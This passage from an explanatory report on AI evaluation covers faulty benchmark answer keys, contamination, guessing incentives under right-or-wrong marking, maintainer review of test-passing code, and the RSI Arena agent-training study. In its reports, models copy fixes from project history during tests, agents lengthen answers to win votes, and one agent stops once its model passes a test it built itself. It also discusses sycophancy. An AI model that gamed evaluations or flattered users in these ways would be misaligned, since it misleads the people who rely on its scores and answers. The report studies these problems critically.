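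Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that correcting these errors raised every model's score but left their ranking similar. A question with a wrong answer key is practically impossible for every model, so it lowers all the scores without changing the order much. But anyone who used the old scores to judge how much difficult mathematics AI could do would have underestimated it.

The headline figures from the three audits also can't be compared directly, because the auditors chose the questions differently:

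| Benchmark | What the auditors reviewed closely | Faulty questions | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because one model often failed them | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, chosen by an automated filter | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | The full set, with AI assistance and then human review | 147 of 350 | 42% |

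OpenAI's 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified covers only problems that a strong model kept failing, though people sometimes quote it as if it described the entire benchmark. The figure is so high because faulty questions are concentrated among those problems. Suppose that ten questions out of a hundred have wrong answer keys and that no model can get them right. A model that scores 30% fails 70 questions, ten of them because of the wrong keys. A model that scores 85% fails only 15, but ten of those failures are still due to the wrong keys. As models get better at a benchmark, their failures on it therefore become weaker evidence of what they can't do.

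### Contamination and test conditions

A model may also score well because its training data included the questions and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its problems and their original fixes come from public code that many developers use to train models.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of Django, a tool for building websites, had introduced that parameter.

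To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions word for word. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so it's hard to say how much the contamination raised any model's score.

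Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the arbitrary function name that the tests require, while a model that works out its own fix will probably use a different name and fail.

Some models found the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' recorded history. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes the history after the reported problem and cuts off internet access.

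Scores also depend on how evaluators run the test. When Epoch AI upgraded the tools and raised the limits it gave models for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, their performance improved significantly. Technical faults can also lower scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, which covers the hardest part of FrontierMath, records that Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on 48 problems. Three problems counted against it because the connection to the model failed even after at least ten retries. If it had solved all three, its score would have been about 25%.

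### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Even when their answer keys are right, most benchmarks give a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know, the same as for a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models continue to hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

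Some of these errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a person's birthday can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the share of errors in the text a model produces is at least about twice the share it gets wrong when sorting a half-and-half mixture of true and false statements. A model that can only guess at random sorts half of them wrongly, so nearly everything it produces on the subject will be false. They also estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

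Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but that would lower its score on most benchmarks. Suppose the model is 30% confident of an answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0. To maximize its score, the model should therefore guess whenever its confidence is above zero.

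Now suppose that a wrong answer costs one point. The guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points on average, so it's better to abstain. More generally, if *p* is the model's confidence and *c* is the penalty for an error, a guess earns

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which is the break-even confidence.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence at which a guess breaks even |
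|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A penalty of one third exactly cancels the benefit of guessing blindly among four options.

Kalai and colleagues compare two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. Suppose both know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and guesses on the other 40 are right 30% of the time. If the benchmark only counts right answers, the cautious model scores 60. The guessing model gets 12 more right and scores 72, so it looks better even though it also makes 28 false statements. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guessing model would score 44 and the cautious model would still score 60.

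Right-or-wrong marking is very common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including SWE-bench and the science test GPQA. In its FrontierMath instructions, Epoch AI tells models that they will get 0 points for either a wrong answer or no answer. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing, so they want to change how those benchmarks are scored.

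The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much hallucination comes from benchmarks. The incentive affects a model only if its developer trains it, or chooses between versions, with such scores in mind. The paper says only that optimising for these benchmarks "may" foster hallucinations, and OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026, still makes scoring central to the argument.

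Adding a penalty also means choosing its size, and no single size suits every use. Someone brainstorming company names loses almost nothing from a bad suggestion, but if a chatbot wrongly tells the woman with the headache to wait until morning, she could die. With a penalty of 99 points, the chatbot would have to be more than 99% confident before giving that advice. The same penalty on an ordinary quiz would make a model withhold many useful answers.

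Penalties also make faulty answer keys more harmful. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a program that accepts only exact matches can fail a valid answer because the key doesn't list that form of it. The model loses one point for such a mistake under right-or-wrong marking, and two if wrong answers carry a one-point penalty. Developers would then have a reason to train models to stay silent on questions the models can answer correctly.

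### Would anyone use the code?

A model could pass SWE-bench Verified without memorising anything or making a lucky guess, and still write code that nobody wants. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A score of 60% on this benchmark is supposed to indicate how well a model fixes software in real life, where the people responsible for a project, called maintainers, decide whether to accept each change.

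METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tested whether project maintainers would accept code changes written by AI models. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models. Most of these changes had passed the automated tests. METR also mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change.

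The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing.

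Many of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. In other cases, the maintainers found that the change hadn't fixed the problem or had broken something else, although it had passed every test. So even if untidy code is only a matter of taste, part of the gap remains. When METR counted a change as successful if a maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models still scored only about half as high as on the benchmark.

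OpenAI found many tests that reject good code, whereas METR mostly found tests that accept bad code. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately looked at the problems that a strong model kept failing. The tests can be much too strict on those problems and still too lenient on many of the rest.

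METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, and better instructions might have prevented many complaints about style. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several models have since overtaken. The maintainers' acceptance rate also seemed to rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the evidence was weak, and weaker still when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

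The result helps explain why AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers in a METR study from early 2025, even though the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. If much of the code that passes the tests still needs repair, some of the time developers save by not writing it goes into checking and fixing it.

### The same key with people involved

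METR compared two standards, automated tests and expert reviewers, so some of the gap it found reflects a change in what counted as success. The British medical trial by Bean and colleagues avoided this problem by using one list of relevant conditions to mark both the models on their own and the people using them. The models on their own still did far better than the people using them.

Errors in the answer key can't explain a gap of about 60 points, because any condition missing from its list would have lowered both scores. The researchers also assigned people to the chatbots at random, so the chatbot users are unlikely to have known less than the control group. A benchmark question presents a complete, orderly case, but a worried person has to work out which symptoms to mention and what to conclude from the reply.

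Someone who saw only the models' own score of 94.9% would reasonably have expected these chatbots to help people identify their condition. In the trial, people assigned a chatbot did worse at this than people who weren't, so the benchmark-style score was misleading about whether the chatbots helped, as well as how much.

Medical knowledge still matters. A model that can't recognise a bleed around the brain from a full description is unlikely to recognise one from half the symptoms. A low score on a sound benchmark can therefore be a good reason to rule a model out for work with patients, even though a high score is a poor reason to trust it.

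### Correcting the key

People who prefer answer keys to votes can reply that these faults were found because there was a key to inspect. An engineer can open a test, point to the function name that no model could have known, and convince anyone who reads it. The key still records what some people judged to be right, but others can check their reasons.

They can also correct old scores. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the program that graded one of the hardest FrontierMath problems. It regraded the models' existing answers and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had got the problem right. It also found an error in the wording of another problem, so it corrected the question and ran the leading models again. Arena can remove suspicious votes or give some votes more weight, but it can't discover in the same way that the woman with the headache voted wrongly, because she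 did prefer the long answer. Calling her vote a mistake would require another standard, such as a neurologist's opinion.

Outsiders can help find errors in a benchmark if they can see the questions. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that a reader noticed a formula that made no sense in the first public sample problem. Epoch AI's site now has the corrected version.

But publishing a benchmark's answer key also makes it easier for models to learn the answers. SWE-bench Verified was public, which let outsiders study its tests but also let its fixes end up in training data. FrontierMath's makers kept most of its problems private, which protected the problems from such leaks but left few people able to check them for mistakes. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the core 300 problems, and Epoch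 AI can't share them without OpenAI's written permission. OpenAI can see most of the solutions, but its competitors can't.

Corrections also depend on someone doing the work. The independent auditor of SWE-bench Pro reported the faults to its maintainers and got no reply. OpenAI needed at least six engineers per problem for its first audit, though it says AI systems have since made such checks much easier. OpenAI has an interest in the results because its own models compete on the benchmarks it audits, but it published detailed examples that others can examine.

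Audits may also find some errors more easily than others. Reviewers who start with the questions that models fail will mostly find answer keys that are too strict, and correcting those raises scores. Keys that are too lenient get less attention because developers have little reason to report points their models didn't deserve. METR found such cases only by paying maintainers to read code that had already passed.

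## Do the models that score best also give the answers people prefer?

Benchmarks contain faulty questions and votes reflect taste, but both could still rank the same models highest. This is hard to check with commercial models, which differ in size, age and training, and whose developers may have tuned them for both kinds of leaderboard. RSI Arena, the October 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which AI agents trained other models, allows a cleaner comparison. Its ten models all started from the same base model, were tested on the same 20 benchmarks and were judged by the same voters.

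### Ten assistants from one base model

Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents six days to turn Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a raw language model from the chip maker NVIDIA, into a usable assistant, though two of the agents joined about two days late. Nemotron had learned from text but had no training as an assistant, and it didn't stop when it reached the end of an answer. Each agent ran on a different leading model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Each had 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one of the chips that train AI models) and $300 for calls to the model it ran on. The agents chose the training data and wrote the code themselves. They were told that the result would be judged by people and on unseen tests, but their instructions named no benchmark and didn't mention safety.

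NVIDIA had also trained the same base model into a finished assistant and released it as NVIDIA Instruct, which the researchers used as a yardstick. For each benchmark, they calculated how far an agent's model had got from the base model's score to NVIDIA Instruct's:

progress = 100 × (model − base) / (NVIDIA Instruct − base)

On the science test GPQA, for instance, the base model scored 14.6, Astra's model 46.0 and NVIDIA Instruct 66.0. Astra's model therefore covered 31.4 of the 51.4 points between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct, or 61%. A model's overall progress is the median of this percentage over 12 benchmarks.

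To find out which answers people preferred, the researchers set up a blind voting site modelled on Arena. It ran for four days, online and at COLM, a research conference on language models. Visitors asked their own question or drew one from a bank of mostly real chatbot requests. The researchers discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers, which left 1,291 votes. They based the ratings on the 795 votes from conversations without web search, and used style control as Arena does.

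| Model trained by | Benchmark progress | Rating | Rank on benchmarks | Rank with voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 1,095 | 1 | 1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | 1,002 | 2 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 1,024 | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 1,038 | 4 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | 938 | 5 | 8 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | 1,025 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 981 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | 887 | 8 | 10 |
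| Kimi K3 | 35% | 982 | 9 | 6 |
| Step 5 Preview | 32% | 934 | 10 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how similar two such rankings are. It is 1 if they have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

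The squared differences in the table add up to 46, so ρ is 1 − 276/990, or 0.72. Without style control it is 0.73. Ten models form 45 pairs, and in 34 of them people preferred the model with the better benchmark results. So the benchmarks were a useful guide to what people would prefer, but their ranking didn't match people's preferences in about one pair in four.

The choice of benchmarks may have helped the two rankings agree. The 12 benchmarks were those on which NVIDIA Instruct beat the base model by more than 10 points, because dividing by a tiny or negative gap would give meaningless results. But the cutoff also limits the measure to skills that NVIDIA's own training had improved. It excludes AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that deducts points for wrong answers. All ten agents' models scored higher on that test than NVIDIA Instruct, although NVIDIA Instruct was the voters' favourite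 before style control.

A developer's own tests can be even less reliable. Gemini stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, when its model had answered 59 of the 60 questions on a test Gemini had put together itself. The model covered only 41% of the distance on the researchers' benchmarks. People still rated it above the models from Muse and DeepSeek, which each took about 1,000 GPU-hours to train.

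### Which benchmarks matched the votes

The overall figure of 0.73 hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Real users' requests, graded by an LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult requests, graded by an LLM judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.82 |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 0.77 |
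| AIME 2026 | 30 competition mathematics problems | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 33 competition mathematics problems | −0.30 |

WildBench ranked the models almost exactly as the voters did, with only four pairs of neighbouring models swapped. But it is also the benchmark most like a vote. Its requests come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that also supplied most of the voting site's question bank, and its judge grades each answer as a whole instead of checking it against a key. WildBench is therefore a cheap way to predict votes but, like Arena's AutoEval, it doesn't check whether the voters were right.

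At the other end, the −0.30 does not show that people dislike models that are good at mathematics. With only ten models, a correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could easily be due to chance. These two tests were also too hard to separate most of the models. Three of the ten solved none of the AIME problems and two more solved only two, so a lucky answer or two could have changed the order. And only 12% of the questions on the voting site were about mathematics of any kind.

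### Missing labels and hidden reasoning

Some models did badly on benchmarks for reasons that no voter would have noticed. GPQA requires answers to end with the line "Answer: X" so that a program can find the chosen option. Step's model left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, although a person reading those answers could have seen which option it had picked. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model's score is almost useless as a measure of how much science it had learned.

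GLM's model had a similar problem with MRCR, a test of finding information in long texts. It left a required prefix off 400 of its 485 answers and scored 2.6. The next version, trained a few days later, scored 17.4. It is unlikely to have improved that much at searching long texts in a few days, so most of the gain probably came from following the format.

Voters strongly favoured longer answers. When they picked a winner between two answers of different lengths, they chose the longer one 72% of the time. That share was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The median length of a model's answers correlated with its rating at 0.78, so length alone would have predicted the votes about as well as the 12 benchmarks did. After style control, the correlation was still 0.72.

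Some of the short answers were probably worse than the ones they lost to. Over a fifth of the answers from DeepSeek's model, which came last, were under 150 characters, or about two lines. That is enough to give a date or a sum, but not to answer most requests for analysis or advice.

Muse's model shows how long reasoning can raise a model's benchmark score but lower its ranking among voters. Muse had trained it to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It solved two thirds of the AIME problems, far more than any other model, while NVIDIA Instruct solved only 21.7% with its own reasoning switched off. But voters ranked Muse's model eighth of ten. They saw only its final answer, which was often short. In 8.6% of cases, the reasoning used up all the space allowed, and the site had to cut it off and ask for a final answer.

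The voting site allowed 2,048 tokens for an answer, including the reasoning, while the AIME test allowed 32,768 at first and 65,536 on a second try. Muse's model typically used about 6,500 tokens when it solved an AIME problem, so the site would usually have cut it off long before it finished the same problem. Because the model was tested under different conditions, part of the disagreement between the benchmark scores and the votes has nothing to do with taste. The site's limit is still somewhat realistic, since people in a chat care how long they wait.

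### What the agents did with the votes

In the study's second stage, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on the 213 to 276 comparisons that included its own model. The agent could see the questions, both answers and the verdict, but not the other model's name. It then had three days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve its model. The researchers didn't tell the agents that voters liked long answers or point out any other pattern.

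The new models went on a second voting site alongside NVIDIA Instruct, which hadn't changed and so allowed a comparison between the two rounds. Eight of the ten models improved relative to NVIDIA Instruct. The median gain was 28 rating points. Progress on the benchmark rose for six models, with a median gain of only 2 percentage points.

| Model trained by | Rating change relative to NVIDIA Instruct | Change in benchmark progress (points) | Median answer length (tokens) |
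|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | +1 | 326 → 322 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −18 | 342 → 460 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | +11 | 519 → 305 |
| Kimi K3 | −13 | 0 | 394 → 468 |

The changes in rating and in benchmark progress had a correlation of −0.19, so a model whose rating had risen was no more likely to have improved on the tests. WildBench scores still correlated fairly well with the ratings, at 0.79.

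DeepSeek's model gained the most by far, and its answers became eight times as long. DeepSeek had added 60 copies of each winning answer from its comparisons to the training data, and had tuned the instructions that the model received with every question. One of the ten agents wrote that length was "the only lever" on votes, and set out to make its model's answers longer. Another chose between versions of its model using a reward model that predicted votes about as well as length did, according to the agent's own test.

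But the agents also found real faults in their comparisons, such as unfinished answers, needless refusals and repetition, and tried to fix them. Step's model gained 98 points without writing longer answers, and Astra's kept its place even though its answers became much shorter. Astra used the votes differently from the other agents, going through the comparisons and writing 76 corrected answers for its model to learn from. Its model gained the most on benchmarks, but voters liked it about as much as before.

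The change that attracted most concern was in MiniMax's model. Its score on StrongREJECT, which measures how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100. Training for approval doesn't explain the rise, because MiniMax hadn't trained on its votes. It had used its model's own answers to public prompts and mathematics problems. The models from DeepSeek, Gemini and Muse, whose agents did train on votes, all became less willing to help with harmful requests. But MiniMax's model also gained 68 rating points, which shows that voters can like a model more while it becomes less safe. In the first stage, too, voters had put Grok's model second among the ten although it gave twice as much harmful help as the base model. Most visitors probably never asked for anything that would have revealed this.

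MiniMax gained more than twice the median gain without using the votes, which also makes it harder to credit them with the overall improvement. All ten agents had three extra days to train, and the experiment had no group that received the extra time without the votes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

### How much ten models can show

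The ratings in the first stage rest on 795 votes for 11 models, and the margins of error are wide. NVIDIA Instruct joined the site only on the third day, and its 95% interval ran from 990 to 1,200. Every gain in the second stage is measured relative to NVIDIA Instruct, so an error in its first rating would affect them all. If that rating was 11 points too high by chance, only five of the ten other models really gained on it, instead of eight. If it was 28 points too high, the median gain would disappear. Such an error is unlikely to account for DeepSeek's gain of 172 points, but it could account for several of the smaller gains.

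The correlations are no more precise. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.72 across ten models is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. In the second stage, the correlation between benchmark progress and ratings was only 0.30, which is compatible with anything from −0.4 to 0.8. The two ranges overlap so much that the apparent drop may be noise. Similarly, with a correlation of −0.19, the study found no link between gains on benchmarks and gains with voters, but it did not rule one out.

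Each agent also trained only one model from one base, so another run might have produced a different order. The voters were attendees at a language-model conference and people who found the site online. Many of them probably know more about chatbots than most users do and may catch mistakes that others would miss, but they still chose the longer answer 72% of the time.

### Reweighting a benchmark to predict preferences

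If some benchmark questions predict people's preferences better than others, a developer could give those questions more weight. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested this using the recorded results of more than 4,000 models on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. The large number of models makes up for the small number in RSI Arena.

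An ordinary benchmark score counts every question equally. Gutierrez and colleagues instead gave each question a weight and added up the weights of the questions a model got right. Suppose model A answers the first two of three questions correctly and model B answers only the third, but people prefer B. With equal weights, A leads by 2 to 1. If the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 1, B leads by 1 to 0.4, which matches people's preference.

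A computer can find suitable weights by going through pairs of models and reducing a penalty for each. If *s* stands for a model's weighted score, the penalty for a pair is

ln(1 + e^−(*s* of the preferred model − *s* of the other))

In the example, this falls from 1.31 with equal weights to 0.44 with the new ones. With thousands of question weights to adjust, a computer could easily find a set that fits the known models by chance. The researchers therefore learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger ones left out of the calculation.

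For models with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the plain average of all questions had a correlation of only 0.15 with the target ranking for helpfulness. The best single task reached 0.49, and the reweighted questions reached 0.71. The reweighted questions put 78% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 54% for the plain average and 50% expected by chance. The answers to ordinary test questions thus contain a good deal of information about which models people like better, but most of it is lost in a plain average.

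But the preferences in this study came from reward models rather than people, because collecting enough votes on thousands of models would have been very expensive. The researchers had the reward models score the answers and treated the resulting ranking as the truth. The 0.71 came from a reward model called ArmoRM. When the researchers used the helpfulness ranking from another reward model, which they call GPT2, reweighting raised the correlation only from 0.04 to 0.33, about what the best single task achieved. Matching a benchmark to "human preference" requires first deciding whose preference to use and who or what can represent it.

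The method also needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. The researchers found in hindsight that 20 well-chosen models could have been enough, but they could not find a rule for choosing those models in advance. They also concede that anyone who already has a reliable preference ranking may not need a benchmark to reproduce it.

Reweighting also makes the score less useful for finding out which model is right more often. A question may get a high weight because the models that get it right also happen to write pleasant answers. The formula allows negative weights, which would make a model lose points for a correct answer. The reweighted score may be a better guide to what people will choose, but it no longer measures how many questions a model can answer.

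### GPT-5 on benchmarks and in blind votes

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the standard model in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o and several others. Users' opinions of it did not match its benchmark results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported scores of 94.6% on AIME 2025, an earlier edition of the mathematics competition used in RSI Arena, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions with marking criteria from physicians. OpenAI also calculated that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error.

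These were the company's own figures, but outsiders' tests were broadly consistent with them. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, the model ranked first of 136 at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. Blind voters seemed to agree, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests* reported that GPT-5 had entered LMArena in first place for text, coding and images. GPT-4o had been fifth a month earlier, according to the bank MUFG's review of the leaderboard, *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026).

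By mid-October, GPT-5 had lost its lead over GPT-4o. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* rated GPT-5 at 1,437 for text, based on 23,629 votes, and a March version of GPT-4o at 1,440. Under Arena's formula, a three-point lead means voters should pick GPT-4o 50.4% of the time. GPT-5 still ranked first for building websites. The site's main ratings already included style control, so GPT-4o didn't catch up just by writing longer answers or more lists. GPT-5's early rating may have been partly luck, or the voters and their questions may have changed.

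A similar result appeared in November 2026, when Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, a rating of 1,503, one point more than the much newer Claude Fable 5.2. Once most answers to everyday questions are good enough, voters may have few chances to see what else a more capable model can do.

OpenAI ran GPT-5's benchmarks with the model set to reason at length, which it noted was the most reasoning a ChatGPT user might get. For ordinary questions, ChatGPT used a version that answered without long reasoning. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* reports how both versions placed in users' votes on the company's own site. After style control, the version without long reasoning tied for first, while the reasoning version came 14th at its lowest setting, 19th at medium and joint last of 22 at its highest. The reasoning versions also placed near the bottom without style control.

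Scale AI thought its method might be responsible, because it collects votes during people's normal conversations. So it asked another group to write questions specifically to test the models. In the resulting 846 comparisons, GPT-5 at the medium setting lost most of its matchups against 11 of 12 opponents. It won only a quarter of those against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model.

On LMArena, however, the order was reversed. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting shared second place, while the version without long reasoning was tenth. The two sites attract different people and questions, and Scale AI also adjusts for how long users wait. Either result alone would have seemed to show clearly whether people like models that reason.

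### The protest over GPT-4o

Many ChatGPT users objected when OpenAI removed the older models on the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint on ChatGPT's Reddit forum. Some users wrote that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that people mourned models they had treated as friends or therapists.

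OpenAI relented within about a day and let paying users go back to GPT-4o. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would watch how many people used the old model before deciding how long to keep it. In a post reproduced in DigitPatrox's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash*, he also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some things about GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

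In the first week, blind voters for the most part preferred GPT-5 and loyal users preferred GPT-4o. By October, the blind voters were evenly split between the two, so a user who thought GPT-4o's answers were just as good agreed with the result of tens of thousands of anonymous votes. The larger gap was between benchmark scores and the preferences of people in general.

The protesters were also judging more than the answers. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, some objected that they could no longer choose a model and that the change had broken routines they had carefully built. ChatGPT now used an automatic switch to pick a version of GPT-5 for each request. In a post that Willison (2025) copied on 8 August, Altman said this switch had failed for part of the launch day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Some of the first complaints may therefore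 have accurately described bad answers caused by this failure. These problems could not affect a vote between two unnamed answers.

Angry posts also don't show what most users thought, because people who liked GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had little reason to write. Those who did write knew which model they were using and had often used the old one for months. They could notice things that a blind voter can't, such as whether a model's advice had turned out well, but they had also grown attached to the old model.

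Part of what they missed may have been flattery. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April for being too agreeable, and it trained GPT-5 to agree less readily. In tests designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI warned in its launch post that such a change can make users less satisfied. But users who found GPT-5 cold may have missed ordinary warmth, which does not harm accuracy. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to have people use each model for several weeks without knowing which one it was, and then check how many of its answers were right.

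## What do people reward when they choose between answers?

Warmth, length, confidence and agreement often come together in the same answer, so it is hard to tell afterwards what people missed about GPT-4o. Researchers can separate these features by changing one, keeping the rest of the answer as similar as possible, and comparing people's ratings. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and used models that are now obsolete. Newer studies have looked for the same tendencies in votes, personal advice and real conversations.

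### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what a single overall rating leaves out. The researchers collected 900 answers, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and recruited crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. One group rated each answer out of five by their own criteria. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error it contained, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself or stating something false. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

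In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about tone, some to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

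The researchers knew what they were testing and could probably tell which tone they were reading, so they weren't neutral judges. But the result suggests how the long headache answer might win a vote. A reader is less likely to suspect a mistake if the answer says firmly that the pain can wait until morning than if it says the pain can "probably" wait.

### Planted errors

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then corrected them by hand. Some versions were short, some contained deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes, and some contained deliberate falsehoods. For a question about coping with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

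In all, 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons between these versions. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom the paper calls experts, judged 200 of them. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings. The table shows how many rating points each change cost a correct answer of about 100 words:

| Change to the correct answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
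| Cut to about 50 words | −121 | −133 |
| One minor factual error | −17 | −25 |
| About three minor factual errors | −59 | −138 |
| About three major factual errors | −66 | −270 |
| Spelling mistakes | −50 | −24 |
| Grammar mistakes | −76 | −54 |

The crowdworkers penalised halving an answer's length nearly twice as heavily as filling it with major errors. By Arena's formula, a 66-point lead means they would pick the correct answer over the one with major errors only about 59% of the time. The experts penalised major errors about twice as heavily as brevity. Each version appeared in only about 30 of the experts' comparisons, so the smaller differences in their column mean little, but the 270-point gap is probably too large to be chance.

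Today's models rarely make mistakes as silly as Floga, so voters now have to catch subtler ones. None of the 2026 studies planted errors in this way, but RSI Arena's voters still favoured longer answers. On Arena, a model's accuracy was still only weakly related to its popularity.

### Agreeing with the user

Many people also seem to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause in HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic had gathered to train its models. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a formula much like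 the one for style control:

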